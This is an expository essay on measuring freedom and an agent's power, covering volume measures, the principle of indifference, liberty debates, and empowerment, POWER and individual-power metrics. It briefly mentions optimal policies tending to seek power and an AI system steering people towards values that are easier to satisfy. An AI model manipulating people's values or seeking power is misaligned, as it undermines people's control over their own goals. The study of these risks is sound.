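Researchers have used averages of optimal values across utility functions to define an agent's power. The result depends on the distribution chosen over those functions, and a uniform distribution is also a choice.

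Mean width is not a measure, because it does not add up over disjoint parts. Cutting the triangle in two leaves the total area unchanged, but the total perimeter counts the cut twice. Area, however, violates the independence axiom for menus. Suppose each agent makes two choices in advance, one from its own options and one between a and c, which anyone could make, and a fair coin then decides which choice takes effect. Agent 1 can now produce distributions that cover 50% of the triangle, while Agent 2's cover only 5.25%. Agent 2 had the larger area before the coin toss was added and now has the smaller one, although both agents gained the same extra choice.

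A ranking by an average of the support function can't reverse in this way, because the coin halves each agent's score and adds the same amount to both. No weighting of expected-utility tastes can therefore reproduce a ranking by area. All-or-nothing tastes, each satisfied only by one exact distribution, can reproduce a ranking by area or any other volume.

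## Choosing the measure

Volume is neutral about values only if the capability space comes with its own coordinates, its variables can be listed and its options told apart without judging what matters, and the sets worth comparing have a size above zero. All of these assumptions fail in ordinary cases. Volume can still look neutral because it ignores everyone's utilities and counts regions of equal size equally, whatever they contain.

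### Coordinates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. Let one machine make any cube with a side between 0 and 0.5, and another any cube with a side between 0.5 and 1. The sizes of their ranges are:

| Measured by | Sides from 0 to 0.5 | Sides from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
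| Face area | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Volume | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The cubes are the same in every row. Philosophers use the example to argue against the *principle of indifference*, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. Here the principle gives the same event three different probabilities.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. If the machines divide the range at a side length of 0.6 instead, the first machine's set is larger by side length (0.6 against 0.4) but smaller by face area (0.36 against 0.64).

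Changing units does not change how sets rank by volume. Switching from feet to inches multiplies every length by 12, and in any number of dimensions a linear change of coordinates multiplies all volumes by the same factor. Fayard and colleagues take as an axiom that rescaling a dimension must not change the ranking. Taking logarithms, however, can change it. The range of incomes from £10,000 to £20,000 is half as long in pounds as the range from £50,000 to £70,000, but about twice as long on a logarithmic scale. The Human Development Index uses a logarithmic scale for income.

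Schwarz points out in *Simplicity and indifference* that the principle of indifference gives equal probability to propositions that are similar in a certain respect, and that someone has to explain which respect. For the cubes, the relevant respect depends on their use, since a buyer who fills them with water cares about volume and one who paints them cares about area.

This problem is less severe for sets of probability distributions. A mixture of two distributions lies on the line between them, at a point determined by the mixing proportion, so an even mixture lies halfway. Only linear changes of coordinates preserve these proportions for every pair of distributions. For a given list of outcomes, the ranking of sets by volume is therefore the same in all coordinates that preserve the proportions, though it can still change with the list.

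### Variables nobody cares about

Suppose a person cares only whether a door is open and whether a lamp is on. One robot leaves both under her control, so she can bring about four combinations. Another robot locks the door, breaks the lamp and gives her a device that puts each of three air molecules in the left or right half of the room. She can now bring about eight combinations, so if we measure her freedom by counting them, it has doubled, even though she controls neither the door nor the lamp. With 100 molecules, she could bring about roughly 10³⁰ combinations.

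Irrelevant variables do not change the ranking if a person has the same independent control over them in every case, because they then multiply every count by the same factor. They distort it when her control over them differs between cases.

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023) uses the word "barren" for options such as new ways to arrange the sand in a desert or a million new ways to make oneself suffer. It also gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A helper can push a box into a large room, where a person could then move it to eight places, or into a corridor with only two or three. The places where she wants the box are in the corridor, but the room scores higher on a count of reachable states.

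A count of outcomes also includes ones that nobody can deliberately bring about. Small nudges to three stars orbiting each other can lead to many different distant futures, but a person who can't predict the effect of a nudge can't choose among them.

One remedy is to ignore everything the person can't perceive. That excludes different arrangements of air molecules from the measure, but it also excludes a colourless poisonous gas. To count the gas but not the molecules, the planner has to know which arrangements of air matter to the person.

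### One option or several

The probability theorist Terrence Fine objected that someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions. Equal weights give different results depending on whether they are assigned to the original alternatives, the combinations or the subdivisions.

Three lamps, each lit or dark, have eight arrangements if we tell the lamps apart, and four if we only count how many are lit. Ann has a switch that turns all three on or off together. Ben must light exactly one lamp, but he can choose which.

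| Equal weight for | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| Each arrangement of the lamps | 2/8 | 3/8 |
| Each number of lit lamps | 2/4 | 1/4 |

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap chose the second scheme for his theory of logical probability, arguing that individuals differ significantly only in their qualities, not in their labels. But if Ben wants to read in a particular chair, it matters which lamp is lit.

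Physicists face a similar choice when they count the ways particles can occupy states. Photons and electrons follow different rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody could have determined this without evidence. No comparable experiment can show a planner whether two arrangements of lamps are one option or two, so he has to decide whether the difference matters.

### Sets with no volume

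A person who divides 24 hours between work, sleep and leisure can choose any point on a triangle in three-dimensional space, and a triangle has no volume. Dropping leisure, which the other two numbers determine, leaves a set with positive area. But if her employer fixes her working day at exactly eight hours, the set shrinks to a line with zero area. She then scores the same as a prisoner whose whole day follows a timetable, even though she can still divide the other 16 hours as she likes.

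A planner can avoid zeros by including every point within some margin of the set. This gives even a single point a positive area, but the ranking may then depend on the margin. Compare a line of length 1 with a disc of radius 0.1:

| Margin | Area around the line | Area of the enlarged disc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.108 | 0.071 |

Choosing the margin means deciding how close a result must be to the one a person wanted before it counts as a success.

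### Uniform and invariant measures

A uniform measure has all of these problems. It also can't be a probability measure on an infinite list of outcomes, because equal weights would add up to zero or infinity. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, among those consistent with what is known. For a finite list with no further information, this is the uniform distribution. For an infinite list, the method requires an extra constraint, such as a known average, and no general theory determines which constraint to use.

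Jaynes also proposed that we should assign the same probabilities in two problems where we have the same knowledge. For example, if nothing we know fixes the scale of the cubes, doubling both ends of a range of side lengths should not change the size we give it. Up to a constant factor, the only smooth measure with this property gives the range from a to b the size log(b/a). The ranges 0.25–0.5 and 0.5–1 then have equal size whether we use sides, areas or volumes, because squaring or cubing the sides multiplies both logarithms by 2 or 3.

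The range from 0 to 0.5 is infinite on this measure. Setting a minimum side length makes it finite, but the choice of minimum then affects which machine has the larger range. With a minimum of 0.1, the first machine does, and with a minimum of 0.4, the second does. The factory's upper limit of 1 foot also sets a scale, so the symmetry doesn't strictly hold. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that no probability assignment can respect every symmetry, though it's easy to respect some.

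The statistician Harold Jeffreys found a different kind of invariant measure in the 1940s, based on how easily data can distinguish nearby values. Distinguishing a success probability of 0.50 from 0.51 takes about 17 times as many trials as distinguishing 0.98 from 0.99, so Jeffreys's measure gives the middle of the range less weight than the ends. Its density is proportional to √I(p), where I(p) is the *Fisher information*, the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the data changes with p. A change of coordinates stretches the scale and alters this density by amounts that cancel, so the size of a set stays the same.

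The measure still depends on how someone plans to collect the data. She might run a fixed number of trials, or she might repeat the task until the first success and record the number of attempts:

| Measure | I(p) proportional to | Size of 0.3–0.7 | Size of 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Jeffreys, fixed number of trials | 1/[p(1 − p)] | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Jeffreys, until the first success | 1/[p²(1 − p)] | 1.19 | 0.96 |

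The sizes can be compared only within a row, but the order reverses twice. An agent's abilities don't change when a tester changes her plan, so this is a strange basis for ranking them. A difference can also be easy to detect without mattering to anyone.

### Weighting by short description

Another approach gives an outcome the weight 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description, usually the shortest computer program that produces it. With a suitable code, the weights add up to at most 1 even for infinitely many outcomes. Most arrangements of air molecules have only long descriptions, so each gets a tiny weight.

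The weights depend on the language, though. Suppose the coast is described as 0, the mountains as 10 and the city as 110. The coast then has weight 1/2, while the mountains and the city together have 3/8. Swapping the descriptions of the coast and the city gives the coast only 1/8 and the other two together 3/4.

This disagreement is limited for general-purpose programming languages, because the shortest descriptions in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But a translator of only 100 bits allows the weights to differ by a factor of 10³⁰. Also, no algorithm can calculate the shortest length in every case.

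The philosopher Imre Lakatos raised a related objection to Carnap's theory, whose results also depend on a language. Scientific progress often changes the language of science, so it would also change the theory's results. A measure of freedom has a further problem, because simple outcomes need not be valuable. The outcome "every molecule is in the left half of the room" has a shorter description than a happy marriage.

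### Weighting by what people want

A planner could instead weight outcomes by how often people pursue them. This easily excludes the molecules, provided the planner can infer people's goals from what they say and do.

The results can be unfair to minorities. If 1% of people practise a particular religion and 30% use a particular road, closing the road reduces the total 30 times as much as banning the religion. People also give up on what they can't have. A generation after a ban, few may still try to practise the religion, and by this measure the ban would then do them almost no harm.

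In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett lists several reasons for a state to be neutral between ways of life, including that its judgments may be mistaken and that everyone can benefit from other people's experiments in how to live. Weighting ways of life by observed frequency serves these aims poorly, because a way of life that nobody has tried yet gets no weight.

### A probability distribution over what is valuable

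*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* proposes a distribution over the utility functions that people may eventually settle on. A situation's score is the support function (the highest attainable expected utility) averaged over this distribution. This score gives partial credit for near misses and little or no weight to goals that can be confidently ruled out.

The paper illustrates the value of waiting with a small agent trained in a version of Sokoban where some boxes hide their colour for two steps. Each box has to reach a target of its own colour, and the agent waited for the colour to appear before pushing.

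The paper leaves open who chooses the distribution, but recommends a very diverse set of utility functions with weights closer to uniform. A uniform distribution over utility functions depends on how someone has divided up the outcomes, just as counting does. Suppose we draw each train's utility independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The best of n trains then has an expected utility of n/(n + 1), so Station C, with its five slow trains to the coast, scores 5/6, while Station B, with one train to each of three destinations, scores 3/4. If we draw one utility for each destination instead, C scores 1/2 and B still scores 3/4.

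### Traffic lights in Albania

Political philosophers have argued about the same problem in measuring liberty. In his 1979 essay *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*, Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Few people worship more than once a week, while city drivers stop at lights several times a day. If we measure freedom by the number of acts that nobody prevents, Albania might be the freer country. Taylor considered this absurd and concluded that freedom depends on how significant the prevented acts are.

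One could reply that Taylor counted badly, because freedom of religion includes many separate freedoms, such as the freedom to pray, teach, publish or meet. Some defenders of negative freedom (freedom from interference by others) count combinations of acts instead of single acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, they also consider how likely interference is. People who can worship only at the risk of prison, for example, lose most plans that combine worship with an ordinary life afterwards.

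Counting combinations isn't enough by itself to measure how much a person has lost. If a religion involves ten acts a week, each of which a person may do or not do, banning it leaves her 1 of 1,024 combinations. At each traffic light, a driver could cross now, cross a minute later or turn back, and a red light removes the first option. Eighteen red lights leave him about 1 in 1,478 combinations, so by this count he has lost more than she has.

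In *A measure of freedom*, Carter (1999) defends measuring overall freedom without judging the importance of particular acts. *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with him, describes it as the first book-length study of the problems of treating freedom as a matter of degree. Garnett explains that Carter measures freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make to her environment. On this measure, the option of doing another similar act typically adds little freedom. Crossing now is physically much like crossing a minute later, so a red light only slightly reduces the driver's freedom. Whether Britain was freer than Albania becomes an empirical question about all the restrictions in each country, including those on travel, speech and work.

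Carter also separates the *specific* value of a liberty, the value of being free to do a particular thing, from its *non-specific* value, which it has simply as a liberty. He can therefore agree that worship matters more than crossing a road without building this into his measure of how free people are.

Measuring options physically also gives odd results. Garnett describes a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers licences in many fonts and layouts, so people have many options but very little variety. Carter regards physical extent as a good approximation of variety, yet a same-sex wedding and a heterosexual one involve almost the same movements, and moving a wardrobe displaces far more matter than marking a ballot paper. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* argues against his account and claims that the objection would cast serious doubt on empirical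 measures of overall freedom in general.

Matthew Kramer accepts that freedom has value whatever it is freedom to do, partly because people make mistakes about which freedoms matter. But he thinks people's judgments of importance are very often correct, so a measure of freedom can use them as weights. Carter objects that such weights are arbitrary or subjective. Garnett disagrees, because people can argue about how strong the reasons for neutrality are and adjust the weights accordingly.

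Some disagreements are about what to count, and arise before anyone assigns weights. The philosopher Will Kymlicka also compares London with Albania, and counts voting among Londoners' freedoms. *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom* rejects this and describes voting as an attempt to oppress others. Philosophers also disagree about which obstacles make a person unfree. Some include any obstacle that another person causes, while others include only those for which someone is morally responsible, so their count depends on a moral judgment.

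As of 2008, the dispute had not produced an agreed way to compare countries. In *Counterfactual Success Again*, Dowding and van Hees (2008) wrote that they aimed to develop a conception of freedom that would eventually make such comparisons possible.

### The neutrality dilemma

Measuring options by volume was supposed to avoid judgments about what is valuable. Weighting options by importance requires those judgments, but ignoring importance gives weight to trivial things such as air molecules and red lights. The economist Robert Sugden argues that even a purely quantitative measure presupposes some evaluative perspective, because someone has to decide what counts as one option.

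Carter responds by counting trivial options and denying that this is a mistake. Someone can measure a country's total freedom in this way and still condemn the country for banning religion. But this total alone is a poor guide to policy, because a government that wanted to increase it might remove a thousand trivial restrictions and leave the ban in place.

Kramer and Garnett include importance in their measures of freedom but limit its role. A state has reason to stay neutral in some disputes, such as those between religions, but not in every dispute about what matters. It can treat all religions alike and still give freedom of worship more weight than the freedom to cross on red. Garnett argues that the measure should also depend partly on pure quantity, to protect against mistaken judgments of importance.

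Such weights reintroduce part of a utility function, but they can require much less information than a complete one. If a ban prevents 10 religious acts a week and traffic lights prevent 30 crossings, the ban is the greater loss whenever a religious act has more than three times the weight of a crossing. Two people can agree that it does without agreeing on the exact ratio or on whether anyone should worship. They would need more precise weights to compare less extreme cases.

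Another response is to use several measures and rank one set above another only when all of them agree. The machine that makes cubes with sides from 0 to 0.6 then ranks above one that stops at 0.5, whichever coordinates we use, but neither it nor the machine that covers 0.6 to 1 ranks above the other. Some critics of the principle of indifference similarly recommend imprecise probabilities for complete ignorance. Someone still has to choose which measures to include, and if the list is long enough, the ranking may add little to set inclusion.

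A fair procedure for choosing the weights could replace a neutral measure. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, for example, treat a person's possible goals alike, although someone still has to say which goals are possible. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* suggests letting everyone who is willing submit a utility function, but people may gain by misreporting what they want. An AI system that acts on the resulting distribution could also steer people towards values that are easier to satisfy. The paper suggests limiting how fast the distribution may change, perhaps to a fixed number of bits per year. This would slow manipulation, but it would also delay the effect of genuine changes of mind.

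## Numbers for an agent's power: channel capacity, average value and goal attainment

Computer scientists usually measure power by scoring a state of the world on what an agent could still do from there. A robot that drives into a dead end moves to a state with a lower score. Empowerment scores a state by the agent's influence over the future, POWER by the rewards the agent could collect, and individual power by the goals a person could attain.

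### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani motivate it in *Empowerment* (2013) by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment is meant to measure this kind of preparedness without reference to any particular task.

The definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent puts a message in by choosing an action A and reads it off from the later state S. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about S in bits, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the action. The difference between them is the *mutual information* of A and S. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any random choice of actions can produce, which information theorists call the capacity of the channel:

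E = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

In the earlier example, Agent 1 can bring about a or b for certain, and Agent 2's choice among a, b and c takes effect one time in ten. If Agent 1 picks a or b with equal chances, the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the action removes all of it, so Agent 1's empowerment is 1 bit. If Agent 2 aims at each outcome equally often, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Knowing the action reduces this only to 1.571 bits, so Agent 2's empowerment is about 0.014 bits.

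In a deterministic world the action determines the outcome, so H(S | A) is 0. The entropy of S is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, and empowerment is then the logarithm of their number. Klyubin and colleagues' original example was a maze in which an agent can move one square north, east, south or west, or stay put. On open ground, the 25 possible two-step action sequences lead to only 13 squares, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In a corner it is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and at the end of a narrow corridor log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

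There is usually no such shortcut when actions have noisy results. The standard algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions, raises the probability of those whose results differ most from the average result, and repeats this until the answer converges. These probabilities are used only to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do or to give it a plan to follow.

Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive, so it depends on the agent's sensors. If a traveller can tell all trains apart, Station C scores log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, B scores 1.58 and A scores 0, which is the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule gives. If she registers only the destination, C scores 0. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula as a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to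 control. Because the states are continuous, the capacity could be infinite, so the model adds sensor noise to keep it finite. The amount of noise plays the same role as the margin around a set with no volume.

An agent's empowerment also depends on whether it knows the current state. Suppose a lamp has a two-position switch with an even chance of being wired backwards. An agent that knows the wiring has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. For an agent that doesn't, each position gives an even chance of light, so its empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, empowerment calculated without knowing the state never exceeds the average of the values calculated for each state separately.

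### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It represents a goal by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The agent collects the reward of each state it passes through and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The optimal value V\*_R(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect from state s.

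Averaging V\*_R(s) over many reward functions almost gives the measure, but two corrections are needed. The total includes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract R(s) and rescale:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*_R(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over a probability distribution on reward functions. Let each state's reward be drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

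- In a state that the agent can never leave, it receives the same reward for ever. POWER is 1/2, the mean of one draw.
- If the agent can either stay or move to a second state and remain there, it takes the better of two draws. POWER is 2/3.
- If the second state always sends the agent straight back, the agent can enjoy a higher reward there only every other step. POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

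POWER, like mean width, is an average of the support function. An agent with no choice still scores 1/2, because every outcome has an average reward of 1/2, so the value of flexibility is only the excess over 1/2. With two lasting options, this excess is 1/6.

The result depends on the distribution. If all the probability goes to the reward function that is 1 in the inescapable state and 0 elsewhere, the inescapable state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across many distributions. They take any distribution and form all the others that can be made by reassigning its rewards to different states. If state A offers a copy of everything state B offers, with the states relabelled, then A has more POWER than B under at least as many of these distributions as B has more than A.

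Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 1 in only one state. The inescapable state is more valuable if the reward is there. The state from which the agent can move to a second one and remain there is more valuable if the reward is in either of those two states, so two of the three possible assignments favor it. This argument avoids choosing one distribution over reward functions, but it counts every assignment equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be far more likely in practice than others.

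### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. In their framework a goal g is a set of states, and a person attains it by reaching any of them. Her capability C_g(s) is

- 1 if g already holds in state s;
- 0 if s is a final state in which g doesn't hold;
- γ × E[C_g(s′)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state.

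C_g(s) is therefore the probability that she will attain g, discounted for delay. POWER assumes the best possible policy for each reward function, whereas this expectation uses a prediction of how she would really act if she were pursuing g, including her mistakes. Individual power combines the capabilities for all her possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

Suppose a traveller at home needs to take a train to a junction, and that train runs with probability 0.8. From the junction, the train to the coast always runs and the train to the mountains runs with probability 0.5. If the train she needs doesn't run, she stays where she is permanently. Her possible goals are to be at the coast, to be in the mountains, and to be anywhere else. Let γ be 0.9 and ζ be 2.

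| Where she is | Coast | Mountains | Anywhere else | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.648 | 0.324 | 1 | 0.61 bits |
| Junction | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.01 bits |
| Coast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

From home, for example, her capability for the coast is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. Once she arrives at the coast, she has attained one goal and cannot attain any other, so her individual power is log₂ 1 = 0.

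### What each axiom forces

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from seven axioms. One of them requires I to be continuous and to rise with each capability. The other six are:

| Axiom | What it requires | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the list of capabilities matters, not which goal has which | Every goal goes through the same function f, with no weights |
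| Independence | A goal with the same capability in two states doesn't affect how they compare | The terms f(C_g) are added up |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with capability 0 changes nothing | f(0) = 0, and f doesn't depend on the number of goals |
| Reliability | Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f curves upwards |
| Delay | Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change the order of states | f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, and reliability requires ζ > 1 |
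| Composition | Power in two unrelated situations adds up | The logarithm |

The delay axiom alone would also allow f to be a logarithm or a negative power. But f must be defined at 0 because some goals are unreachable, and neither of these is, which leaves only positive powers.

This measure adds across situations that don't interact. Suppose a person faces two such situations, and each of her goals combines a goal for one with a goal for the other. Her chance of attaining both is the product of the separate chances, so the sum over all pairs of goals is the sum for one situation times the sum for the other. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the two logarithms. If she can choose freely between two goals in one situation and among three in the other, she has six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 2 + log₂ 3.

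Neutrality and independence closely resemble the axioms that led Pattanaik and Xu to rank sets by the number of options they contain. When every goal is either certain or impossible, individual power is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. Reliability, delay and composition determine how uncertain goals count, but they don't help decide which goals to list.

### What the axioms leave open

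Heitzig and Potham give six further axioms for the capability C_g. These imply that C_g(s) must be an increasing function of the expected value of some increasing function of C_g(s′), but they don't require either function to be simple. For example, C_g(s) could be γ times the square root of the expected square of C_g(s′). An even chance of reaching a goal at the next step would then count as 0.71 before discounting, rather than 0.5. Heitzig and Potham describe their use of the plain discounted probability as a pragmatic choice.

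The value of the exponent ζ is also open, and changing it can reverse a ranking. For example, if one person is certain to attain one goal and another could attain any of three goals with probability 0.5 each, their sums are 1 and 3 × 0.5^ζ. The second person has more individual power if ζ is below about 1.585, and less if it is above.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly because of a symmetry. Suppose there are k possible outcomes and each is a goal. If a person fully controls which one occurs, her power is log₂ k. If chance picks one and she has no influence, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They interpret these as opposite cases, in which either she or nature is all-powerful, and the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign only when ζ = 2. This symmetry gives no reason to think that people trade off reliability against variety at this rate.

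The list of goals matters most. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belongs to at least one goal. They warn that the list can distort the score if it includes many more variations of some goals than of others, or if some goals are much broader than others.

In an appendix they suggest avoiding a separate list by making each state a goal. If no two paths lead to the same state, and she heads for any goal one state at a time, this gives a recursion:

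2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ P(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′)

where P(s′) is the chance that she reaches s′ next if she tries to. Someone who makes two free binary choices in a row has seven states within reach, including the present one. Her power is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits without discounting and 2.39 bits with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. The recursion is much cheaper to compute. But whoever builds the model decides how finely to divide the world into states, so it moves the choice of goals into the choice of states.

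### Where the scores disagree

In this example, several agents each choose once and then keep the outcome forever. Every outcome is a goal, individual power is not discounted, and ζ = 2. Rewards for POWER are again drawn uniformly. The starting state belongs to no goal here, so individual power can be negative.

| Agent | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses freely among a, b and c | 1.58 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
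| Agent 1: chooses a or b | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Agent 2: choice takes effect one time in ten | 0.014 | 0.525 | −1.06 |
| Always gets a | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gets a, b or c at random | 0 | 0.5 | −1.58 |
| Chooses among 1,000 outcomes, but the choice takes effect 30% of the time | 2.1 | 0.65 | 6.5 |

The agent that always gets outcome a has no choice, yet it has more individual power than Agent 2, which has a little choice. It also has more than the agent that gets a random outcome, though neither has any influence. Individual power therefore isn't purely a measure of options, since it also increases with certainty about the outcome.

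The agent in the last row scores higher than Agent 1 on both measures in bits but lower on POWER. Each time the number of outcomes doubles, the scores in bits rise, with no upper limit. POWER can't exceed 1 here, and the 70% of cases in which the choice has no effect bring it closer to 1/2.

Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step problem like these, their score, individual power, is at least as high as empowerment if the person acts optimally and ζ is 1. For Agent 2, individual power would then be log₂ 1.2 = 0.26 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.014 bits. The inequality can fail if ζ is 2, as the table shows, or if the person makes mistakes.

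### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

Heitzig also co-wrote *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which connects the two scores through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer who doesn't know the goal could learn about it by watching those states. If there are N equally likely goals, goal revelation is at most log₂ N bits.

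The paper proves that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from her actions ≤ empowerment

where B is a number calculated from individual power. Three arguments establish the chain:

1. Suppose no sequence of states satisfies two goals at once. An observer can then guess that her goal was whichever one she attained. If her goals are equally likely, this guess is right with a probability of at least 2^I/N. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, limits how uncertain someone who guesses this well can be, and B is the information that must remain.
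2. Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so what happens can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey.
3. Empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting, and her actual behaviour is one of them. The paper uses a generous version of empowerment, which lets her react to what she sees and counts the whole sequence of states, not just the last.

If I is positive and c = 2^I/N, the lower bound is

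B = cI + (1 − c) log₂[(N − 2^I)/(N − 1)]

and if I is zero or negative, B is 0. For example, let a person have two possible goals and attain whichever she pursues with probability 0.9. With ζ = 1, individual power is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits and B is 0.53 bits. With ζ = 2, individual power is 0.70 bits and B falls to 0.30. If her failures look the same whichever goal she had, the true goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

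B must lie below empowerment, but individual power itself need not. The proof also assumes that no goal already holds at the start, which contradicts Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state belong to a goal.

### Influence without attainment

None of the bounds holds in reverse. To show that empowerment doesn't guarantee revelation, the paper describes a person with four possible goals, each to enter a particular room. She has three steps, and a robot chooses whether to connect her controls to the doors or to a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals.

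| Controls connected to | Distinguishable futures | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining her goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 8³ = 512 | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Doors | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the board, she can flip one of seven switches or wait at each step. With the doors, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three times, or enter none. A robot that maximises her empowerment would give her the board, and adding switches or steps can increase the board's advantage without limit. Even with the doors, 1.70 of the 3.70 bits come from being able to delay or stay out, which doesn't help someone who wants to be in a room.

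Revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. If we swap the wires for the person with two goals and a 0.9 chance of success, pursuing each goal produces the other. An observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal just as well as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But she never gets what she wants, so B is 0. The same holds for any rewiring that sends every goal to the wrong outcome, provided that pursuing one goal never produced another before the rewiring. A robot rewarded only for revelation would have no reason to prefer the working controls.

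### Simulations

The paper also compares the scores in random one-step problems. Each state has eight actions and five outcomes, and every outcome is a goal. The outcome probabilities for each action are drawn uniformly from all possible distributions. The simulated person always takes the action most likely to attain her goal. There are 1,000 environments with 50 states each, and ζ is 1.

The bounds held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and B 0.274 bits. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice the average empowerment. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty about the goal, 1.687 bits remained because different actions could lead to the same outcome. Another 0.138 bits remained because two goals required the same action in about a third of the states.

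The paper uses Kendall's τ to compare how the scores rank the 50 states within each environment. This statistic is the share of pairs of states that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Scores compared | Average τ | Same state ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and B | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and B | 0.58 | – |

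The agreement on the best state is stronger than the paper's comparison to a coin flip suggests, because two random picks from 50 states would coincide only 2% of the time. The state with the highest B was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But agreement weakened in larger problems. The τ between empowerment and revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

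The paper acknowledges that these conditions favour agreement, because they include no irrelevant switches or crossed wires. An exponent of 1 also violates Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom, so the simulations don't test the version of individual power that they recommend. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, carried out the derivations and wrote the code under the direction of one of the authors. The small examples are easy to check by hand, but the simulation results depend on that code.

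### Estimating revelation from records

Individual power depends on what would happen if a person pursued goals she may not have, and records of her behaviour can't show this directly. The paper derives another lower bound on goal revelation that an analyst can estimate from records, even when goals overlap. It requires the share P of interactions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, and the average number K of goals that each interaction satisfied, intended or not. With N equally likely goals, K/N is the success rate one would expect if behaviour had nothing to do with the goal. The bound is

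P log₂[P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)]

With ten possible goals, a success rate P of 80% and two goals satisfied per interaction, the bound is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. If P fell to 20%, the rate expected by chance, the bound would be 0. But if people never attained their own goal while still satisfying two others, the bound would rise again to 0.32 bits, because consistent failure is also informative. An analyst who wants to know whether people are losing power therefore needs P as well as the bound. She also needs to know which goal each person was pursuing, and her answer will be unreliable if her list of goals is poor.

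## Several objectives at once: vector rewards and the Pareto frontier

POWER and individual power combine many possible goals into one score, while multi-objective methods keep the goals separate, at least until someone has to choose between policies. At each step the agent receives a *vector reward*, a list of numbers with one entry per objective, so each policy has a list of totals.

Suppose a robot fetches firewood and water for a camp. In a day it can bring ten loads of wood, ten loads of water, or only four of each, because it loses time switching. Its three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

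One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policy that scores (4, 4) would dominate one that scores (4, 3), but none of the robot's three policies dominates another. All three therefore lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no available option dominates.

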